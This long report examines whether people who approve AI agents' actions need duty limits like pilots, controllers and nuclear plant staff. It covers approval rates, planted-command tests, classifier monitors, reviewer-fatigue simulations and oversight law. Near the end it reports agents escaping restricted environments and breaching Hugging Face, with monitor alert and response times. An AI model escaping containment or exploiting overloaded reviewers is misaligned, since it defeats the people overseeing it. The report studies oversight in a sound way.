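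The rules distinguish between two remote jobs. A remote driver can do some or all of the driving from a distance and needs a state permit, a suitable licence and a driving record without disqualifying violations. A remote assistant gives the vehicle guidance while the software keeps control. The department had planned to require permits for assistants too, but dropped the plan after companies objected. It accepted that assistants do not drive, and that permits would be a burden in a job with frequent turnover.

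The permit is meant to improve the state's oversight of a person's driving record, not their sleep or hours. During the consultation, the department changed its requirements for test drivers and remote staff on permits, licences, records and what the staff must be able to do. None of these changes added or removed a limit on hours.

California also stopped requiring companies to report every time someone switched off the automated system. They must now report cases in which a test driver took over because a system failure affected the vehicle's driving. The department argued that the old figures included many routine and precautionary takeovers and revealed little about safety. But if companies had matched every takeover with shift records, researchers could have studied fatigue by checking whether test drivers intervened less often as a shift went on.

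### Germany's rule for people who drive remotely

Germany has a clearer rule on hours, but it covers people who steer vehicles remotely, not people who monitor automated driving. The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030. It requires remote drivers to follow the applicable rules on driving and rest times, and makes the company that keeps the vehicle responsible for ensuring that they do. A remote driver may control only one vehicle at a time.

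The ordinance doesn't set a number of hours. The most obvious rules for it to refer to are the European Union's limits for professional drivers. An older research paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives the normal maximum as nine hours of driving a day. According to an Austrian case on the legal database JUSLINE, drivers must take a break of at least 45 minutes, which they can split into two parts, after four and a half hours of driving.

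Those limits cover goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and passenger vehicles for more than nine people. If the ordinance refers to these limits, they would apply to someone driving a heavy truck remotely, but someone driving an ordinary car from a similar set of screens would be covered only by the general law on working time.

Local authorities can add conditions when they approve an area for remote driving. According to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, these may include restrictions on operating times or requirements for staffing the control station, such as an additional safety supervisor. An authority worried about night work could therefore restrict it without waiting for a national limit.

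The German ordinance also requires each company to have independent researchers study how remote driving affects remote drivers and traffic safety, and to submit yearly interim reports. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle is registered, so the first final reports are not due before December 2028. Companies must also check regularly that remote drivers still drive safely, by accompanying or recording trips or by testing them in a simulator. If the studies record performance by time of day and time on task, they could help regulators base limits on remote driving instead of borrowing them from truck driving.

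### Seconds to react, or time to read

A safety driver has to notice a problem and act while the vehicle keeps moving. In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and respond. Remote drivers have even less time, because video takes time to reach them and their commands take time to reach the vehicle. The German ordinance requires extra precautions when these delays total more than 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

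A person reviewing an AI's plan normally decides before the AI acts on it. If the reviewer looks away for five seconds, or even falls asleep, the AI doesn't carry out the plan until the reviewer approves it. The reviewer can also reread a difficult plan or leave it for a rested colleague, while a safety driver has to react immediately to a pedestrian in the road. The slow reactions measured in laboratory studies of sleep loss are therefore less dangerous for plan reviewers than for safety drivers.

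The reviewer's main risk is approving a plan without understanding it. Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who has stopped using it to check the plan, and a camera like ATG's would show only that the reviewer was facing the screen. The Tempe crash is more relevant here, because complacency does not depend on how quickly a person has to react.

Some AI systems may proceed unless a person stops them within a set time. Their reviewers are much like safety drivers, since a lapse of attention lets the action go ahead. A long queue can have a similar effect if the employer expects reviewers to clear it quickly. Of the people in this field, remote assistants are the most like plan reviewers, because they advise software that does the driving itself. Unlike the others, they don't need a permit in California.

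## People who approve the actions of AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. Many of them ask a person for permission before a step that could have consequences. The agent shows the command it proposes to run, the file it would change or the payment it would make, and the person approves or rejects it. Most of these people are programmers, analysts or scientists rather than employed reviewers. They gave the agent its task, and they answer its requests while doing other work.

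The most detailed figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public interface. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells a coding agent, Claude Code. The company can count its users' approvals, but it also has a commercial interest in interrupting them less.

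### How often people approve

In its original default mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and warns that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

If nearly all commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, just as a cytotechnologist correctly calls most Pap smears normal, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In Anthropic's comparison, users rejected 39% of the outlines that Claude Code can present before starting a whole task, but 3% of individual permission requests. They clearly read some of what they are asked to approve. But they may reject an outline because they prefer a different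 approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and Anthropic considered most of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

People also review less as they gain experience. The February study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. However, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

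That interpretation is plausible, but the figures can't show whether these users catch as many dangerous actions as before. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

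Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which includes writing instructions and reading results as well as approving actions. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so someone who stays at the screen has little time to do anything else before it ends.

### A test with planted commands

To find out how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect.

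The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also tested the same commands in its auto mode, where a classifier (a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%).

The drop from 17% to 5% resembles approval fatigue, but the study's design can't separate fatigue from other causes. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic did not measure tiredness, so the testers could have been bored, sleepy or used to harmless requests.

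Shorter sessions would have made little difference in this study, even if the number of prompts caused all of the decline. If every tester had caught dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 36 more and still missed about 870.

Airport baggage screeners do far better, detecting 85% or more of planted threats in the field studies. They search images for a living, know that some threats are planted and learn afterwards whether they found them. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and had no warning that anything dangerous would appear. Their own files weren't at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic's result is a reasonable guide to how people treat prompts that interrupt another task, but a poor one to what a trained, full-time reviewer could achieve.

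Anthropic also analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's finding. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

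Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. With auto mode, the person therefore reviews fewer requests, and those requests come from sessions where actions have already been blocked.

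Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to working systems. Its engineers had found that the classifier missed 17% of only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions. They considered the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Human review is therefore likely to continue longest where mistakes do the most harm. In the experiment, requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone, but an attentive specialist might catch many more that the classifier misses.

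### What workers say about mental fatigue

Researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies about how tiring it is to supervise AI. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from excessive use or monitoring of AI tools. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it at some point.

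The survey links this fatigue to supervision in particular. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight said they put 14% more mental effort into their jobs and experienced 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Some described a "fog" or "buzzing" that made them leave the computer for a while, and others said they made more small mistakes.

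These figures are all self-reported, and nobody tested the workers' attention or counted their errors. Someone who feels exhausted may still review well. People can also perform badly while feeling fine, as Van Dongen's volunteers did after two weeks of short nights. A single survey also can't establish that oversight caused the fatigue, because companies may assign the most oversight work to people whose jobs were already demanding.

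The survey also covered much more than approving agents' actions. Rogelberg's example of high-oversight work is reading and interpreting text from a language model. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26%, compared with 18% among software developers and about 9% among managers. Marketing staff are unlikely to spend much of their time approving shell commands, so much of the fatigue probably comes from other uses of AI.

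Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, of a 200-person American technology company. They found that AI tools increased employees' workload, which led to more burnout. They suggest doing work with AI in fixed blocks of the day and pausing before difficult decisions. BCG's researchers found less brain fry where managers provided training and support. Neither group reported how long people can supervise AI before they start to miss things.

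### A simulated reviewer who gets worse

If reviewers become less reliable as requests accumulate, sending them more requests could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation. The simulated reviewer's reliability, r, is the probability of catching a dangerous action that reaches them:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Load is the number of actions the reviewer has already judged, and C is the number they can judge before their performance declines. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, and the catch rate r then falls by two percentage points with each further action. At 45 actions, r is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. From 65 actions on, r stays at its minimum of 0.2, so the reviewer misses four out of five dangerous actions.

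Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them chosen because they were difficult cases. He labelled 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 dangerous enough to block. A language model, helped by fixed rules, gave each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen threshold ran automatically and the rest went to the simulated reviewer.

A dangerous action could get through in two ways: the filter might let it run without review, or an overloaded reviewer might approve it. Raising the share of actions sent for review reduces the filter's mistakes but increases the reviewer's. Turan tried different thresholds and found the lowest total for three values of C:

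| Actions before decline (C) | Best share to send for review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw all 125 actions, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only 80 of the 125. Without the assumed fatigue, the best policy for this weak filter would have been to send almost everything for review.

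Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind these percentages and tested no people. To see how far reviewers would agree, he had three language models label the actions, with one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict. They agreed only moderately. The cautious model labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. The table uses Turan's own labels, so another person might have counted different actions as dangerous.

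The assumed curve also differs from Anthropic's results. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. The formula leaves out elapsed time and recovery during breaks, so it predicts the same reliability for a person who reviews 65 actions in one hour as for someone who spreads them over a week. It therefore can't be used to decide how long a reviewer should work or rest.

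The argument behind the simulation is more useful than its numbers. If reviewers get worse with each additional request, someone has to weigh that effect against the chance that the request is dangerous. Whether a middle setting is best depends on how quickly reviewers get worse and how good the filter is. There would be little reason to send routine actions to anyone if the filter caught almost every dangerous one, but heavy review, even by tired people, could be justified if it missed many.

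The same formula also shows how much staffing could matter. Suppose the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list and C is 25. One person reviewing all 125 actions would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones. Two people reviewing half each would miss about 23%, and three reviewing a third each would miss about 7%. These figures depend on the same untested curve, but they suggest that hiring another reviewer is an option to consider alongside adjusting the filter.

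Turan also warns that attackers could exploit an overloaded reviewer, a danger that computer security teams already know from their alert systems.

### Breaks, planted errors and time to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually erodes the attention and skill that supervision requires. They want developers to design agents around what a human overseer can realistically do, and they ask employers to organise the work differently. Their proposals include:

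- enforced breaks that prevent very long sessions;
- rotation between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it;
- shifts that spread long or high-stakes tasks across several people;
- planted errors, with a break, a change of task or retraining for someone who misses one;
- separation of roles, so that nobody who benefits from an approval has to decide on it.

Air traffic controllers and baggage screeners work under versions of some of these measures. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation and human attention, but they did not test the measures on people who supervise agents and do not say how long a session or break should be.

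Planted errors would be the easiest to introduce, because software can insert them into the normal flow of requests. They could show whether a team's reviewing gets worse during the day, but one miss would be a poor basis for judging a person. Buser found that ranking baggage screeners reliably takes about 100 planted threats. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance instead of improving oversight.

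The largest change to present practice would be to have different people start an agent and approve its actions. A programmer who starts an agent usually wants it to finish, and each rejection delays their own work. Someone with no stake in the task would have less reason to approve quickly, but would also know less about what the agent was supposed to do. Surgeons raise a similar objection to handoffs, because a rested colleague may not know the patient.

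*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) shows how much work checking a plan can involve. It reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to be typical, so the final numbers were close enough to pass.

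The scientists found the mistake only when they traced how the agent had reached its answer. Even a well-rested reviewer who looked only at the result would have approved it. An error that is harder to see could arise because two programming languages number video frames differently. An agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame and still produce a plausible graph.

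Tracing the agents' steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a fairly simple geography question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading those messages at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour. An employer who expects a reviewer to answer within a minute has in effect decided that nobody will read the record. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that one way groups of agents can fail is that oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

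Passi and Singh recommend that organisations provide "dedicated time, training, and staffing" for oversight and treat it as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload. They also want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo the work. Their evidence is detailed cases from scientists who mostly examined the agents' work afterwards. Passi and Singh did not measure fatigue or compare reviewers who had more time with those who had less. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two publications aren't fully independent support for the same recommendations.

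### Do many decisions wear people out?

Breaks and limits on volume make most sense if making decisions is itself tiring. Psychologists use the term "decision fatigue" for the idea that people's choices get worse as they make more of them. Andersson and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with a large set of healthcare data and found no evidence for it.

This is a serious problem for any argument that bases a cap on approvals on decision fatigue in general, and for Turan's curve, in which every review beyond capacity makes the next one worse. Real decisions by working professionals are better evidence than an assumed formula, even if the decisions were of a different kind.

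The finding doesn't rule out approval fatigue, a learned habit that can occur in people who aren't mentally tired. Healthcare staff have less opportunity to learn it because patients differ and many need something done.

If habit is the main problem, occasional planted errors may help more than a break. Anthropic could separate habit from fatigue by repeating its experiment, giving a random half of the testers a break and randomly changing the share of dangerous commands. Fatigue would be the likelier explanation if detection recovered after the break, and habit if it improved only when dangerous commands became more common.

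### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can notice anomalies, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues note that overseers must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much.

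Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in some products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys.

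Neither article mentions working hours, breaks or the number of decisions one person may review. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could reasonably include enough colleagues and enough time, but the article lets organisations decide how to arrange their own resources. An employer could therefore appoint a trained person with full authority to stop the system and give that person 1,000 decisions a day without breaking a specific limit in either article.

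The provision closest to a staffing rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This reduces the risk from one person's lapse, but it doesn't prevent schedules that leave both people exhausted.

Most of the approvals that Anthropic counted probably fall outside these articles. A coding agent does not become high-risk under the Act just because it can delete a company's database. The programmer who approves its commands is covered only by the limits on hours in general working-time law, which does not distinguish reviewing from other desk work.

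## What the limits have in common and where they differ

Regulators limit different things in different jobs and grant exceptions in different ways. The table compares the main rules covered so far and adds the rules for staff at American nuclear power plants, which have the clearest written procedure for exceeding a limit.

| Occupation | What the rule limits | Main number | Who enforces it | Exceptions | Evidence that the limit reduces errors |
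|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, US | Flight duty period and rest | 9 to 14 hours of flight duty; 10 hours of rest | FAA | Up to two extra hours for unforeseen events; approved fatigue risk management systems | Moderate: accident statistics and laboratory studies |
| Airline pilots, India | Night duty | Two landings between midnight and 6 a.m. | DGCA | Waivers for the whole industry | Indirect: research on the body clock |
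| Air traffic controllers, US | Rest between shifts; time on position | 10 hours of rest; two hours on position | FAA, which also employs them | The FAA and the union can agree on changes | Indirect: controllers sleep too little, but nobody has counted missed conflicts |
| Medical residents, US | Shift length and weekly hours | 28 hours; 80 hours a week on average | ACGME | Relaxed for two national trials | Mixed: four randomized trials with conflicting results |
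| Cytotechnologists, US | Slides per day | 100 | Federal and state inspectors | None above 100 | Limited: two small workplace studies |
| Baggage screeners, Europe | Time on task | 20 minutes | National aviation authorities | One monitored experiment | Weak at an ordinary pace, better at a fast one |
| Nuclear plant staff, US | Working hours and rest | 16 hours in 24; 26 in 48; 72 in a week | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Waiver for one person after an assessment | Weak: waivers have become rarer, but this isn't a count of errors |

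Fully qualified American radiologists and people who approve the actions of AI agents have no comparable limits. Uber set its own limits for its safety drivers.

The ratings in the last column are low partly because it is much easier to show that tired people make more mistakes than to show that a particular limit prevents those mistakes. A limit may only slightly change how much people sleep, or it may change their workload at the same time.

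### Who the nuclear rule covers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted its current fatigue rules in 2008. The rules, in Subpart I of Part 26 of its regulations, mainly cover operators, maintenance workers and security staff.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains why the rules leave out many engineers. A tired engineer could miscalculate how much power an emergency generator must supply, but a second engineer must check the calculation and a third person must approve it. The NRC therefore focused on people with hands-on tasks, whose mistakes could do harm more directly. This reasoning assumes that the people who check the work are alert, but the limits don't seem to cover their hours either.

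The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 26.205 Work hours* sets these limits:

- Nobody may work more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48 or 72 hours in any seven days.
- Staff must have at least 10 hours off between work periods, or eight if a crew is changing schedules.
- They must have at least 34 consecutive hours off in any nine days.
- The plant must also either give them a minimum number of days off or keep their average to 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks.

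Someone who works 16 hours on Monday can therefore work at most 10 on Tuesday. The weekly limit allows six 12-hour shifts, but the longer-term average prevents a plant from scheduling that every week. If the plant uses the days-off rule instead of the average, people on 12-hour shifts get an average of two to three days off a week, depending on their job, with security staff getting the most.

A break during a shift counts as work unless the person has a reasonable opportunity to sleep and somewhere suitable to do it. Unlike the limits for airline pilots, these limits are the same by day and by night, but plants have a general duty to schedule shifts so that their length, frequency and order don't cause impairment.

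The requirements for days off are looser during the first 60 days of an outage, when a reactor is shut down and maintenance staff have more to do. The limits on hours worked in a day, two days and a week still apply.

### How a plant grants a waiver

Waivers apply to one person at a time. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions* requires four steps:

1. A shift manager or senior site manager decides that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem, or to keep the site secure.
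2. A trained supervisor assesses the person face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins.
3. The supervisor considers at least the past 14 days of work, the time of day and whether fatigue could affect tasks that matter for safety, and decides whether the person should work only under certain conditions.
4. The plant records the circumstances, the work and period that the waiver covers, and the reasons for both decisions.

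As far as practicable, plants may use waivers only for circumstances they could not reasonably have controlled. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, four people repair an important piece of equipment that has broken down, working in pairs on successive 12-hour shifts. The manager decides only once that the repair justifies waivers, but a supervisor must assess each person before every work period.

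Each year, the plant must review the hours of anyone who received more than one waiver. It must also use the waivers to judge whether it has enough staff, so a plant that routinely relies on them has to record evidence that it is understaffed.

The assessment is the procedure's weak point because the regulation does not require a test of alertness, so the result depends on what the supervisor notices and what the worker admits. A supervisor may want the repair finished. Workers may not recognize their own fatigue, since Van Dongen's volunteers barely noticed their decline after many short nights. Workers may also have reasons to keep quiet. Before the 2008 rule, POGO, a group that campaigns on government oversight, claimed that plants had sent guards to psychiatrists, given them bad schedules or fired them for saying they were too tired to work.

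Plants don't need waivers during a declared emergency, when the limits on hours do not apply.

### The 2026 proposal for staff who can't leave the site

In June 2026, the NRC proposed another exception, for what it calls a sequestration event. This is a situation in which staff have to stay at a reactor because of unavoidable outside conditions, such as severe weather, an epidemic or a failure of local infrastructure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would let a plant use looser limits for up to 60 days without granting each person a waiver:

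| | Normal limit | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Work in any 24 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Work in any 48 hours | 26 hours | No fixed limit |
| Work in any seven days | 72 hours | 86 hours |
| Rest between work periods | 10 hours, or 8 in some crew changes | 10 hours |
| Longer rest | 34 hours in any nine days, plus days off or a 54-hour weekly average | Six days off in any 30, and at most 14 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts |

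Seven 12-hour shifts come to 84 hours, so a person could work every day for two weeks. Someone who worked 12 hours on 24 of 30 days would average about 67 hours a week. Without the 48-hour limit, a plant could also schedule two 16-hour shifts with only the 10-hour break between them.

These figures are outer limits. The plant would also have to use fatigue measures that provide reasonable assurance that staff remain fit for duty. But the proposal does not specify where staff should sleep. This matters when they can't go home because, as at Colgan, time off is less useful without a quiet place to spend it.

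The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is proposing the new exception mainly to reduce paperwork. Its present exceptions cover plant emergencies but not other times when staff can't leave the plant, so plants have to issue many waivers or apply for exemptions. The proposed limits are consistent with those the NRC allowed during the COVID-19 pandemic at some plants that requested exemptions and used other controls to manage fatigue. The NRC cites this precedent in explaining the new exception but gives no figures on errors or sleep under the pandemic limits.

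The same proposal would end the annual reports on waivers and fatigue that plants send to the NRC. According to the NRC, waivers have been few and have declined since the limits took effect in 2009, which it regards as proof that the limits work. The decline shows that plants exceed the limits less often, but staff may still make as many mistakes as before. Plants would still keep their records for inspectors, but the NRC would no longer receive the yearly figures on which it bases its argument.

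Pillsbury, a law firm, says the proposal would preserve minimum protection against fatigue. It says unions may resist a separate plan to screen workers for drugs as they pass through a portal, but it mentions no objection to the new limits on hours. One could reasonably object that the plant would decide when an event qualified. The plant would have to document its reasons, but it would need the NRC's permission only to continue beyond 60 days.

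Temporary exemptions can also follow one another. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK*, the NRC allowed some staff at the Palisades plant in Michigan to work under the looser outage limits for 60 days from 6 January 2026. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Workers Get Overtime Exemption for Two Months* (2026) describes a further exemption for periods in March and April.

The NRC accepted comments on the proposal until 27 July 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which follows the NRC's published schedule, gave 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The existing limits apply until a final rule takes effect.

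### Physiology or bargaining

Sleep research supports the direction of most of these limits but rarely the exact number. The pilots' limits follow the research most closely, because they are shorter for duties that run through the circadian low, but the FAA set aside the sleep specialists' advice on jet lag. The FAA and the controllers' union negotiated the current rest requirement before a midnight shift, and the cap on slides came from expert consensus.

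The nuclear limits have a similar history. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*, a 1982 policy already recommended no more than 16 hours of work in 24 and 72 in a week. It allowed 24 hours in any 48, while the present rule allows 26.

The Federal Register (2011) records that the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, found the rules on days off too complex and inflexible and asked for an average of 54 hours a week over a calendar quarter. The rule now offers that average as an alternative, but over six weeks at most, a stricter limit than the industry requested. A six-week average allows three 72-hour weeks if the other three are 36 hours long, whereas a quarterly average would allow about twice as many long weeks.

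A negotiated limit can be reasonable. Alertness declines gradually and people differ, so researchers can't identify a single hour at which work becomes unsafe. Workers and employers also know which schedules they can keep to. But both may prefer long shifts, which give workers more days off and reduce employers' staffing costs, while passengers or patients bear much of the risk.

### When there are too few qualified people

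When staff are short, the pressure falls on whatever the rule doesn't fix. India's regulator relaxed the night limits themselves, American controllers worked more overtime, and residents in ROSTERS looked after more patients. The slide cap leaves less room for such adjustments because it limits the work directly. Once every cytotechnologist has reached the maximum, the laboratory has to hire someone or report results later.

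Employers can also do less work, as when an airline runs fewer flights or a control tower without a spare supervisor accepts delays. These options are unpopular because people notice the reduced service immediately but don't see the mistakes it prevents.

The nuclear rule's annual review of waivers helps expose a staff shortage, though the rule doesn't solve it either. An industry-wide waiver, like India's, can hide which employers are short of staff.

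### Workload and handoffs

ROSTERS provides the clearest evidence that shorter hours can increase workload. The Boston trial avoided this problem by adding an intern. Controllers may also have to handle traffic for more of each shift, but because of the FAA's staffing plan, not shorter hours.

Shortening a pilot's duty period doesn't make each flight busier. The slide cap limits the number of slides reviewed per hour as well as the total.

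Frequent staff changes do less harm when each item is a separate decision. A baggage screener who takes over after 20 minutes doesn't need to know about the previous bag. A doctor who takes over a patient needs to know what happened overnight, and an operator who takes over a reactor needs to know which equipment is out of service.

The nuclear rule allows for this by letting plants exclude the handover from the hours they count, so staff have no reason to rush it to stay within a limit. The exclusion covers only the time needed to pass on information and responsibility safely, not briefings, training or waiting for a late colleague. But one handover may fall within the 10-hour break, so a half-hour handover can reduce the actual rest to nine and a half hours.

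### Fixed limits or managed systems

Fixed limits are easier to enforce than a fatigue risk management system because an inspector can compare a timesheet with a number, and an employer can't argue that its staff are an exception. But a schedule can comply with the limits and still leave people exhausted, as the controllers' midnight shifts did.

A managed system could catch such schedules because it tracks sleep and performance as well as hours. The best evidence for it is the baggage-screening experiment, in which longer sessions under close monitoring made almost no difference to detection. However, that experiment was small and tested only one limit, not a complete fatigue risk management system.

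The two national hospital trials provide weaker support. Flexible shift lengths did little measurable harm, but the hospitals still had to follow the 80-hour weekly limit and weren't using a fatigue risk management system.

Employers can also turn a managed system into a formality. Laboratories seem to have done this by setting nearly all cytotechnologists' individual limits at the legal maximum. An employer that runs its own system holds most of the data and pays for any extra staff that the data show it needs.

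The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) presents the June package as a move from prescriptive rules to performance-based standards. The package's exception for staff who can't leave the site combines the two approaches, because plants would choose their own fatigue measures but stay within fixed maximums.

The NRC's separate proposal for very small reactors would give employers more freedom. As Pillsbury describes it, some operators could design their own fitness-for-duty programme, which covers fatigue as well as drugs and alcohol. They would have to show either that an accident would cause a radiation dose of no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) even if nobody intervened, or that no credible human error could cause a larger dose. As with the rules for American cargo pilots, strictness would depend on how much harm a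 mistake could do.

The evidence favours combining the two approaches, as the NTSB and the controllers' panel wanted, over choosing between them. An employer has the best case for exceeding a fixed limit when it can measure errors directly, as airports do with planted threats. Airlines and nuclear plants have too few serious accidents to judge a schedule that way, so they must rely more on simulators, reports of smaller mistakes and estimates of how tired their staff are.

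## Whether reviewers of AI plans need duty limits, and what a rule would contain

Whether reviewers of AI plans need duty limits depends on when they review, how quickly they have to answer and whether anyone can undo a mistake. People who approve an AI system's changes to an electricity grid overnight would probably need limits on their hours. A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands during the working day has more to gain from fewer and clearer requests than from duty limits. The evidence on hours comes from other occupations, so applying it to reviewers of AI plans is an inference.

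### Agents that run through the night

Agents can work at any hour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If agents submit plans all night and need prompt answers, people have to review some of those plans during the circadian low. An employer that relies on on-call staff would be asking people who have just woken up to make decisions.

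Many reviewers will never need to work at night, because their work can wait until morning. For example, Anthropic's staff review agents' activity afterwards instead of approving it in advance. They read about 50 records a week, almost always within a week of the activity. If each record took 15 minutes, 50 would take 12.5 hours, less than one full-time job. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, so the records people never see are a bigger worry there than tired reviewers.

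An employer could also cover the whole day without night shifts by passing the work between three offices eight hours apart. This suits self-contained plans better than long-running tasks, which need a careful handoff. A large AI company may have trained people in all three places, but a regional grid operator probably doesn't. Security rules may also prevent the operator from giving a foreign office access to its controls, so it would still need a night shift.

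### Incidents that outlast a shift

Even a company whose reviewers normally work by day may need them at night when something goes wrong. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took much longer. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in a simulation of the incident, OpenAI's upgraded monitoring could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Covering 30 hours would take at least three ten-hour shifts. Without a duty limit, the people who know most about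 the problem may keep working after their shifts end.

Incidents can also create a backlog. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flagged cases would take nearly two years to clear at 50 a week. They acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency, but it would have to bring in more people, work them longer or spend less time on each case.

The usual objection to duty limits is that emergencies are the worst time to send experienced people home. The nuclear rule lifts its limits on hours during a declared emergency, because operators can't leave a damaged reactor unattended. But an AI company can often pause its agents, so nobody has to approve plans while exhausted. The objection is stronger for a grid operator whose AI system is helping to keep the power on.

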